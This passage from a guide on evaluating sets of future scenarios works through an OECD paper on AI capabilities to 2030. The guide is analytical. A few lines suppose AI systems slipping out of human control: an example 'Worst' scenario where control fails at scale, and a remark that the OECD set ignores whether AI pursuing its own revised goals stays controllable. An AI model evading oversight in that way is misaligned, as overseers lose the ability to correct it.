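The Centre for Future Generations also deliberately left out one future, in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team left it out because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered this future unlikely. Stating the reason is good practice, because users can then decide whether it applies to them. A ministry considering a ban on such models should probably add the missing future, since a set that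 shows mainly their dangers will make a ban look better than it may be.

### Inherited blind spots

Types based on what people have already imagined may leave out the same scenarios those people overlooked. *Instant Futures* shows how much people draw on familiar stories. Its researchers sorted 88 students' stories about undesirable futures into seven categories and named five of them after popular works of science fiction, such as the film *Wall-E*. They concede that the names are somewhat arbitrary and that the students didn't simply copy the originals. Still, if many people draw on the same stories, collecting more of their images adds less evidence than collecting the same number of independent ones.

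A fixed list of generic futures can keep scenario writers from leaving out types that are out of fashion. Dator reports that for most of his career people didn't want to consider collapse, and that even many futurists left it out to please their clients. After the 2008 financial crisis, collapse became almost the official future for some people. A set written in either period could have been one-sided, and checking it against a list of all four types would have shown this.

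The four types are broad enough to include events nobody has foreseen. Collapse, for instance, covers any cause. But this breadth also lets people force almost any future into one of the types, so they may never discover that they need a fifth. Raters should therefore be able to answer "fits none". If both raters give that answer for the same scenario, the judge should keep the scenario and describe what makes it different.

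Critics may also suspect that the types reflect one culture's stories. *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health* describes Dator's types as the result of decades of cross-cultural research. Dator's examples of values for a disciplined society lend this some support because they include Hawaiian aloha, Christian charity and the Muslim ummah. However, he left out unchanging futures and futures in God's hands, although many people have believed in both. Hunt and colleagues admit that Market Forces may be business as usual for the United States but not everywhere.

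The film-based types depend on whose films the researchers watched. *Beyond Star Trek*, a study of Latin American science fiction, treats such stories as "a cultural essay" rather than predictions. On that view, the six types are evidence about the cultures that made the films.

Judges can reduce this problem by asking people from different countries to describe a future before they see the types. Someone from a country without a leading AI company might describe schools and courts that stop working when a foreign supplier raises its prices. It isn't obvious which type this future belongs to, and none of the four example scenarios includes it.

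### Filling every type

Filling every type can also lead to formulaic scenarios. *Evolution of framework foresight part 5 archetypes* recommends taking the drivers that affect a topic, working out how each driver would develop under each type, and building the stories from the results. For *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health*, the team split into four groups, and each drafted a 400- to 600-word scenario for its assigned type. All four groups considered the same eight drivers, which makes their scenarios easy to compare.

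The drawback is that each group knew its ending before it looked for causes. A group that has to write about a collapse will find a cause for one, so its scenario needs the same checks as any other.

Writers can also avoid being formulaic by including more than one scenario of the same type. Dator's space exercise had five futures, including two of continued growth, because four weren't enough to capture people's main hopes and concerns. In a project on Bulgarian health care, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *A Hybrid-Method Scenario Approach for Resilience* combined Dator's types with a technique from Herman Kahn for varying a scenario.

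Dator advises against leaving out any of the four types. This makes sense for a workshop meant to challenge people's assumptions, but it is too strict for a small set that tests one plan. For a two-year plan, a well-argued explanation of why a disciplined society could not emerge in that time is more useful than a weak scenario about one. The team's disbelief in a type is not enough reason to omit it, and usually means they should look at it more closely.

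## Best-case, worst-case and middle scenarios

Many teams never consider types of future because they think first of a simpler scheme, with a best case, a worst case and something in between. According to *Scenario forecasting*, part of an OTexts forecasting textbook, forecasters usually generate many scenarios but present these three. Even the participants Dhami and colleagues trained to write scenarios produced roughly this set. The scheme is useful for some purposes, but seldom for testing a plan.

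### One line from good to bad

Writers usually build the three cases by pushing every factor in the same direction. For a product launch, Hoover, in *How many scenarios would be ideal to select?*, suggests a pessimistic case in which customers adopt the product slowly and the market may also be small. In the optimistic case they adopt it quickly and the market may also be large, and the middle case has values near the average. These cases omit a product that sells fast in a small market or slowly in a huge one. The company should know about both possibilities, because the first could leave it with an idle factory after two years and the second could bankrupt it before sales pick up.

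Pushing everything in one direction also makes the extreme cases less likely than they look. In 1972 Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the world would have all the oil it wanted, and called it "three miracles". As Wack explains, the company's exploration staff saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in each oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all provinces at once. If there were just three provinces and the finds were independent, the chance would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. The scenario also needed two other miracles. The producing countries had to be happy to use up their reserves, and because there would be no spare capacity, no war, accident or peak in demand could occur.

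Shell's planners did this deliberately, to show managers how much had to go right for business to continue as before. Writers of ordinary best cases rarely point out how much has to go right. Good outcomes can have a common cause, though. A better drilling method, for example, would have raised the odds in every province. It is then reasonable to combine the good outcomes in one scenario, but the writer has to name the cause.

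The middle case has the same problem, because every factor has to end up at its middle level, much as all thirteen trends had to continue for Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection to hold.

In *The How-Likely Case* (2010), a strategy consultant doubts that anyone can tell which futures are the best, the worst and the most likely. Which are best and worst depends partly on whose interests count. Cheap electricity is close to a worst case for the Finnish company's wind farm, but its customers would be delighted. A set of scenarios ranked on a single scale from good to bad can't show this difference.

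### The pull of the middle

McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* claims that people who see three scenarios always pick the middle one. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), an article about Wack's work, similarly says that managers who get three scenarios on a single dimension will be tempted to treat the middle one as the most likely, and that those who get one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario will be tempted to split the difference. Both claims rest on consultants' and planners' experience. Neither source counts how often this happens, and "always" is surely too strong.

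The experimental results are less clear. Schnaars and Topol reported in 1987 that people may prefer optimistic scenarios to pessimistic ones, which differs from a pull towards the middle. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave participants figures for past demand for a product and asked them to forecast demand and decide how much to produce. Some participants also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for the next period. These participants made less accurate forecasts, so their production decisions were further from the optimum.

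Goodwin and colleagues found signs that the participants concentrated on whichever of the two scenarios matched the latest figure, rather than taking a middle position between them. If recent demand was above average, they focused on the optimistic scenario. This was a short-term forecasting task, so it is weak evidence of how a board would use scenarios for 2030, but it suggests that people are drawn to what resembles the present.

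That would also explain another of McKinsey's observations, that managers choose the one or two scenarios closest to reality as they currently experience it. They dismiss the outer ones because these "won't happen", or because all bets would be off if they did. In ordinary times the scenario closest to the present is usually the middle one, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart, though they would differ in a boom. One of several reasons people predict too little change, according to Schoemaker's notes to *Scenario Planning* in MIT Sloan Management Review, is that they start from the present and don't move far enough from it.

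Scenario writers have this habit too, so their extremes are often too mild. A McKinsey article mentions an investment bank that in 2001 took a 5% fall in revenue as its worst case, which proved far too optimistic. When oil cost $120 a barrel, the article's author presented a scenario with oil at $70. Somebody asked about $10 and was told that this was unnecessarily radical, but the price soon fell below $50. In the Long Now Foundation's *Scenario Planning for the Long Term*, Peter Schwartz, a co-founder of the scenario consultancy Global Business Network, recalls that the firm once gave Mexico three scenarios that amounted to good, better and best. The peso collapsed two weeks later. Schwartz blames a lack of diversity among the people in the room.

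A quick way to test the worst case, which McKinsey recommends, is to list extreme events from the past 30 or 40 years and check whether the scenario set contains anything comparable. This works less well for AI, because that period contains few events on the scale people worry about.

### When three cases are enough

The three cases are quick to write and easy to understand. They can also prompt early contingency planning, as OTexts notes. They suit decisions about reserves particularly well. A hospital deciding how much generator fuel to store needs to know about the longest power cut it might face, during the coldest week, with the roads closed. Combining the bad outcomes makes sense here because the hospital has to be able to survive them all at once.

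Some evidence from finance supports the design. Since January 2007, the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to publish a high, a central and a low estimate of the value of each company they cover, called the bull, base and bear cases. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts*, Peter Joos describes a study of these estimates from 2007 to 2010. Companies with a wider spread between the bull and bear cases had larger changes in their business the following year, so the analysts' extreme estimates contained information about risk.

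Joos also credits scenarios with reducing optimism, but the base cases stayed too optimistic throughout the period. The benefit seems to have come from the spread, so a reader who looked only at the middle figure would have missed it. The analysts were also estimating the value of a company, which is a single number, so their estimates always fall on one line from low to high. The study is therefore weak support for using three cases to describe the state of AI in 2030, which isn't a single number.

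### Finding the official future

The middle scenario often repeats what the organisation already expects, which GBN calls the "official future". Scearce and Fulton (2004), in *What If?*, GBN's guide for non-profit organisations, define this as the shared beliefs about the outside world that a group implicitly expects to come true. These beliefs can be unpleasant as well as hopeful.

Scearce and Fulton advise finding it by interviewing people inside the organisation and examining what the existing strategy implies. The team drafts a summary, shows it to the interviewees, and then tests it on outsiders. Finally, decision-makers discuss whether the draft matches events in the world and the organisation's actions.

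*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* (Ramirez, Lang and colleagues) uses a closely related idea, the "ghost scenario". At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers produced 15 assumptions that everyone agreed the business held. The team had thought about climate change mainly in terms of cutting emissions, but the resulting scenarios led it to consider what would happen to the crops Fazer buys. Unum, an insurer in Britain, also reviewed its strategy documents, board minutes and announcements. Two of the article's four authors work for these companies, so the success they report needs independent confirmation, but the method takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

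Documents are useful because a budget shows what people are prepared to pay for, whereas in interviews they describe their hopes. The difference matters for AI developers, who announce ambitious targets. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. An organisation tries to achieve such a target, but the target becomes part of the official future only if other plans would go wrong without it.

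Take an invented developer with the same target and the following plans.

| Document | Content | Assumption behind it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring plan | 300 more research engineers by 2029 | AI will not have taken over their work | A2, progress continues |
| Training schedule | A new model every six months, without gaps | No failure will force a long halt | B1, control is reliable |
| Legal budget | Two people for regulation | Governments will demand little | C1, little that binds |
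| Sales plan | Prices fall by only 10% a year | Few rivals can match the product | D1, a few firms lead |

Together, the assumptions give A2 B1 C1 D1, the Steady scenario from the example set. The announced target implies accelerating progress, as in Best, but the company is preparing for Steady.

The developer might object that it is hiring engineers in case it misses the target. That would be sensible, but the judge should still ask what the company would cancel if the automated researcher came two years late. If it would cancel nothing, the target is only an ambition. But if the company has borrowed money that it can repay only with the researcher's help, it is assuming that it will meet the target, and the set needs a scenario in which it doesn't. The judge can also ask a government, for example, whether its tax forecasts depend on office workers keeping their jobs.

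### What is wrong with the example set

The example set's four scenarios are the three-case design plus an official future. Control of AI is reliable in Best and patchy in Middle, and it fails at scale in Worst. Readers can tell from the names how they are meant to feel about each. As outlined, nobody in these scenarios gains in one respect and loses in another.

Even with a fourth scenario, managers can still settle on the middle of the set. If they drop Best and Worst as too extreme, they are left with Steady and Middle. In both, progress continues and a few firms have the strongest systems, so a plan that depends on either assumption would go untested. Steady is also the only scenario whose name makes it sound like the normal course of events.

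Deleting Steady would be a mistake. Wack writes that a surprise-free scenario rarely comes to pass but is essential, because managers who recognise nothing in a set will find it threatening and reject it. McKinsey recommends a base case because decision-makers deserve a clear view of what is most likely. This advice partly conflicts with McKinsey's warning about the middle scenario. Planners can follow both by labelling one scenario as the official future, listing the assumptions behind it, and not placing it halfway between two others.

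### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to use an even number of scenarios, so that none is in the middle. McKinsey recommends at least four, and a book on scenario planning quoted by the blog Business901 reports that Shell found four useful for encouraging divergent thinking. A fourth scenario is another story to write and read, however. An even number also achieves little by itself, since people can split the difference between two scenarios or choose the inner pair of four, and how the scenarios differ matters more. Shell's first company-wide set had four consistent scenarios that covered a wide range, but its managers could not base any decision on them. Wack's ideal was three scenarios, the surprise-free one and two that describe different worlds.

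Neutral scenario names have almost no drawbacks. McKinsey suggests two to four memorable words, and advises against "bull, bear and base". A name should identify the main development without judging it as good or bad. Readers will then take a little longer to see which scenario is dangerous, which may be a problem in a public warning. The Mont Fleur team chose some names that expressed judgements, such as Ostrich and Icarus, and these suited a national debate.

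Mixing gains and losses in a scenario takes more work. The table keeps the combinations behind Steady, Best and Worst but changes one level in Middle, from a few leading firms (D1) to many (D2).

| Old name | New name | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | More of the Same | Leading firms, and customers who get reliable systems | Smaller firms, and people with little legal protection against wrong decisions by AI |
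| Best | Fast Research | Patients who get new treatments sooner | Office workers who lose their jobs before they can retrain |
| Worst | Systems Down | Companies that kept enough staff to work without AI | Patients and bank customers who go without services for weeks |
| Middle, with D2 | Free Copies | Small companies and poorer hospitals | Leading firms and their lenders |

Users can no longer rank these scenarios immediately, so they have to ask how each would affect them. A trade union and a hospital, for example, would probably judge Fast Research differently. However, the stories become longer, and a writer can try too hard to balance good and bad outcomes. If thousands of people died in Systems Down, a paragraph on the companies that profited would be misleading and tasteless.

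Free Copies also makes the remaining repair by adding a scenario in which the official future fails early. In the spring of 2027, someone publishes a system that matches the best private ones and that anyone can download. Prices collapse, and the leading firms struggle to pay for data centres they have already ordered. Hospitals get strong systems for free, but no company can withdraw a faulty copy, which helps to explain why control is patchy. The early date matters because a failure in late 2030 would let the developer carry out nearly all its plans first. The change also adds a level that the set lacked, though the new storyline, like any other, still needs grounds.

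Managers may resist a scenario like this more than any other. In 1972, Shell's planners presented a set of scenarios that contradicted the company's official future. No more than a third of its critical decision centres acted on the set in the following months.

Preparing for an early failure that never comes also costs money. In 1973 Shell's planners therefore added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came five or fifteen years late. They thought neither would happen, but used them to measure how much the company would regret preparing too soon. The AI developer can use More of the Same the same way. If it delays a data centre because of Free Copies, but prices hold until 2030, the cost of the delay is the sales lost by then.

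## A full check of a published set of AI futures

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI could develop. The paper was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but does not represent the OECD's official views. It aims to give governments a range of plausible paths for AI capabilities as a baseline for policy discussions, and it assigns no probabilities to them.

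They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine technical experts, extended past trends and used foresight methods such as driver mapping. An OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios. The evidence runs to October 2025.

For a baseline, plausibility, traceability and coverage of possible AI capabilities matter most. A ministry testing a policy also needs scenarios that differ in other ways, such as who controls the systems, so the set should be judged separately for each use.

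### The scenarios and their scores

- Progress Stalls: the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025 and need a lot of human help.
- Progress Slows: AI systems are useful assistants for well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days.
- Progress Continues: they can carry out digital projects that would take a person about a month.
- Progress Accelerates: they match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities, while robots still lag behind.

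Each scenario also has two variants, such as Digital-Only AI, in which physical abilities fall further behind. Hobbs and colleagues score nine abilities in every scenario from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, so the judge can copy most of the coding from the paper.

| Ability | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
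| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

### Do the parts fit together?

Three pairs seem most likely to conflict. The ratings are one reader's judgement, on the scale from −3 to +3.

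| Pair | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls, investment stays high | −1 | Investors would have to pay for years without better systems, but companies could still earn money from existing ones. |
| Progress accelerates, public acceptance declines | −1 | Opposition could lead to limits, but development can go on in private. |
| Human-level problem solving, robots below human level | +1 | Software has been improving faster than robots. |

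None of these is a contradiction. A second rater might change each rating by a point but would be unlikely to give any of them −3.

The numbers and the stories fit less well. Each scenario includes estimates of the longest task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. For software engineering in Progress Continues, the estimate is 24 days. Hobbs and colleagues convert minutes into days of 24 hours, so this is 576 hours of work, or 72 eight-hour days. In the story, such projects take about a month. A reader who knows only the story will imagine much weaker systems than the extrapolation implies.

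The paper also contains smaller errors. One passage gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a task length of 217 minutes, but the table used for the extrapolations has 137, which is probably right, since 2 hours 17 minutes is 137 minutes. The task length for scientific questions is "more than a month" in Progress Slows but only "1 month" in Progress Continues, although the faster scenario can't have the shorter task. The ability scores for "today" describe systems from late 2024, while the task lengths start from systems of 2025. These mistakes are easy to correct, and the paper passes on traceability because it shows the working needed to find them.

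The check on causes gives no clear result, because each scenario has several alternative causes. Progress might stall because current methods reach their limits, investors withdraw, the public becomes cautious or policy gets in the way. Hobbs and colleagues accurately call the four scenarios "scenario classes". But a government would respond differently to a stall caused by a financial crash than to one caused by its own laws, so a ministry would have to choose one cause before using the scenario.

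### Grounds for the boldest claim

The boldest claim is that AI systems reach human level in nearly all cognitive abilities by 2030. It depends on at least three smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the paper | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can keep enlarging their training runs. | Estimates allow runs with 10,000 times the computing of GPT-4. They might need 6 gigawatts, when all US data centres use about 20. | Partial |
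| AI systems speed up AI development. | In two sets of trials, programmers with AI tools worked roughly 26% to 30% faster. In another, experienced ones were about 20% slower. | Partial |
| Systems learn continually from experience. | Unspecified breakthroughs in how systems store and retrieve information. | Missing |

The trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence for or against claims about the tools of 2030. The claim about continual learning is the weakest. Hobbs and colleagues explain how developers might approximate continual learning with larger memories and frequent retraining, but this supports the score of 4 in Progress Continues rather than the 5 in Progress Accelerates.

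The paper's precedent is the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. This shows that progress on one measure can speed up when a new technique arrives, but not that AI will get such a technique by 2030.

The curve for this scenario adds no further support. Hobbs and colleagues assume that task lengths first double in seven months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, though they admit that the 10% is "relatively arbitrary". The doubling times add up to 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the curve reaches infinity in about 2031. The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30%, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with no speeding up.

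If we rate the scenario by its weakest claim, its grounds are missing. It should still stay in the set, because some of the nine experts considered this level plausible by 2030, and lowering the learning score to 4 would remove the unsupported claim and leave most of the scenario intact. But the paper doesn't report how many experts held this view, and the experts consulted mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues.

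Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not sufficient to discount any of the scenarios. This test is easier to pass than one that requires positive reasons to believe a scenario. They also list reasons for and against each scenario, which few scenario sets include. Progress Accelerates is the only one with more reasons against (five) than for (three). But the number of reasons is a poor guide to the strength of the case. For example, one reason given for Progress Stalls is that further algorithmic innovations may not emerge, which restates part of the scenario.

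### Nobody reacts

Governments, investors and the public appear in the scenarios only as possible causes of faster or slower progress. AI 2027, by contrast, describes who reacts to what in almost every month. In Progress Accelerates, AI systems can do nearly all professional work done on computers, but the scenario describes no response from any minister, trade union or competitor. The judge has no reactions to test, so the result is "cannot tell".

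Leaving out the user's own government makes sense, because the scenarios should be used to test its policies. GO-Science, the British government's science office, excludes British policy from its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for this reason. That set still describes what the United States, China and the leading companies do, whereas Hobbs and colleagues leave out everyone's reactions.

The omission also limits which paths of progress the set covers. If a serious accident in 2028 led governments to halt training, rapid progress would level off. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, but none of their four scenarios or eight variants follows such a path.

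### Nine abilities on one line

At first sight, the set looks very diverse. Each of the nine abilities scored 2 or 3 in late 2024, so there are 32 possible levels from the starting scores up to 5. The four scenarios include 29 of these, all except level 4 for social interaction and level 5 for the two physical abilities. On average, two scenarios differ on 7.8 of the nine abilities. The most similar pair, Progress Stalls and Progress Slows, differs on four.

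These figures are misleading because the nine abilities rise together. No score falls from left to right in the table, so the abilities amount to one factor, the pace of progress.

The variants are more useful in this respect. Simple Robots, a variant of Progress Slows, has better physical abilities than Digital-Only AI but is worse at problem solving, creativity and learning, so neither is simply more advanced. A labour ministry would care about the difference, since Simple Robots threatens warehouse jobs more and Digital-Only AI threatens office jobs more. Using Progress Stalls, Simple Robots, Digital-Only AI and Progress Accelerates as the set loses one level, leaving 28 of the 32, but raises the lowest distance from 4 to 6.

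Even this selection varies only what AI systems can do. Hobbs and colleagues name other uncertainties in a short section on social, economic and institutional factors. The table reduces five of these uncertainties to two levels each and shows how the four main scenarios treat them.

| Factor | Levels | In the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | stalls; slows; continues; accelerates | One level in each |
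| Investment | falls; stays high | Both, as alternatives |
| Public acceptance | declines; is broad | Both, as alternatives |
| Policy | slows development; supports it | A possible cause |
| Capital, chips and talent | concentrated; spread out | Not mentioned |
| World markets | fragmented; open | Not mentioned |

The scenarios present four of these 14 levels as definite, all of them about pace. Including levels presented only as possibilities raises the total to 10. The count of four is the right one for testing a plan.

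Hobbs and colleagues' reason is that they consider the direction and size of these influences uncertain, and they refer readers to another OECD paper that explores them. OECD's *AI's potential futures* also introduces a separate OECD report on risks, benefits and policy. Dividing the work this way is reasonable for a baseline of capabilities. It is less convincing as support for Hobbs and colleagues' final advice that policymakers should consider the full range of trajectories when they develop policies, because a policy can succeed or fail at the same level of capability.

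GO-Science's set shows how much this matters. It scores five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six factors.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

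AI systems are equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In the first, unemployment stays stable because people remain involved in most tasks. In the second, unemployment rises to recession levels and income tax revenue falls. Suppose a labour ministry wants to fund longer unemployment benefits from income tax. The plan might work in the first future but run out of money in the second. Progress Continues is compatible with both, so the ministry can't use it to test the plan.

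Any two GO-Science scenarios differ on at least five of the six factors. This count slightly overstates how different they are, since some of the differences are only one point. The set also has no scenario in which progress stalls, since even its lowest level of capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The ministry could therefore combine Progress Stalls with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It would have to write a social and economic background for Progress Stalls and then check the new set.

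### Missing types and the official future

Progress Stalls and Progress Slows are continuation futures, and Progress Accelerates is a transformation. Progress Continues could be either. The set has no collapse or discipline future. The remark that policy might deliberately stall development comes closest to discipline, and a writer could expand it into a scenario about a society that chooses to use less AI.

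This result is less certain than the others because the types describe societies, while the scenarios mostly describe machines. A second rater could reasonably answer "fits none" for all four.

The four scenarios have neutral names and no single middle option, but they still vary along one dimension. Users may therefore settle on the inner two, especially since the consulted experts expect something close to them. No published set can include the user's own official future.

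The assumptions shared by all four scenarios are easier to find. Hobbs and colleagues state one, that the different abilities keep advancing at roughly their current relative speeds, and relax it in the variants. They leave another unstated. They do not discuss in any scenario whether people can keep AI systems under control, even when the systems pursue broad strategic goals and revise them on their own. For a ministry concerned with safety, this is probably the most serious gap in the set.

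### Events since publication

By February 2026, when the paper came out, the best systems could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, according to METR figures reported by GO-Science. In the Progress Stalls scenario, task length levels off at four hours. Twelve hours is within the set's range for 2030, which runs from four hours to more than a month, but the bottom of that range is out of date. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level.

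The value is also above all four curves for early 2026. Starting from 137 minutes, even the Progress Accelerates curve would take about 15 months to reach 12 hours, which would be around the end of the year. Starting from 217 minutes would shorten this to about 12 months, still later than early 2026. This is a good reason to review the set early, although one measure of software tasks is not enough to conclude that AI as a whole is accelerating. GO-Science warns that the measure does not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work.

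The set has no factor for control, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are neither inside nor outside its range.

### Order and cost in practice

The times below are rough estimates for one judge who already knows the methods and has a paper of about 70 pages to check.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the paper, settle the purpose and criteria | 4 hours |
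| Code the scenarios, count levels and distances | 1 hour |
| Rate critical pairs, compare stories with numbers | 2 hours |
| Check the causes | 30 minutes |
| Test the grounds for the boldest claim | 5 hours |
| Check the reactions | 1 hour |
| Ask what the writers screened out | 30 minutes |
| Test the assumptions of one plan | 2 hours |
| Sort the scenarios into types | 30 minutes |
| Find the user's official future | 3 hours |
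| Compare the set with later events | 1 hour |
| Fill in the form | 1 hour |

This adds up to 21.5 hours, or nearly three working days. A second rater who repeats only the coding and the judgements needs perhaps one more day. The check on causes is short here only because the scenarios aren't tied to particular causes.

It helps to do the coding first, although checking single scenarios before the whole set is still the right order for a final verdict. For this paper, the coding takes an hour and is enough to show that the scenarios differ mainly in pace. A ministry that needs to test a labour policy could stop there and look for another set, saving the five hours it takes to check the boldest claim.

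### The report form

The form should fit on one page, with the coding attached. This one is for the invented labour ministry.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Set | Four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, published February 2026 |
| Purpose | The writers': a baseline of AI capabilities. The ministry's: testing a plan for longer unemployment benefits. |
| Criteria | Consistency, plausibility, relevance and traceability for each scenario; diversity and coverage for the set |
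| Raters | One. A second should repeat the coding and ratings without seeing the first results. |
| Consistency | Pass. Correct the task lengths before quoting them. |
| Causes and reactions | Cannot tell. The scenarios list alternative causes, and nobody reacts. |
| Plausibility | Partial for the boldest scenario, if its learning score drops to 4 |
| Relevance | High for the baseline, low for the benefits plan |
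| Traceability | Pass, but ask for a list of rejected scenarios |
| Diversity and coverage | 29 of 32 ability levels, but only 4 of 14 levels once social and economic factors count |
| Verdict | Suitable as a baseline. Not sufficient for testing the plan. |
| Likely disagreements | Whether continual learning has partial or no grounds; whether levels mentioned as alternatives count; whether the types apply |
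| Gaps accepted | No discipline future, because the plan runs for only two years |
| Gaps to fill | Job losses, tax revenue and control of AI systems, using three GO-Science scenarios |
| Next review | January 2027, or earlier if systems complete month-long software tasks half the time |

The review date should depend on how quickly the evidence changes. GO-Science developed its previous set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It released the replacement only 14 months later, after capabilities, investment and international politics had changed. An annual review would therefore be too slow for a set whose lowest scenario was out of date in the month it was published.
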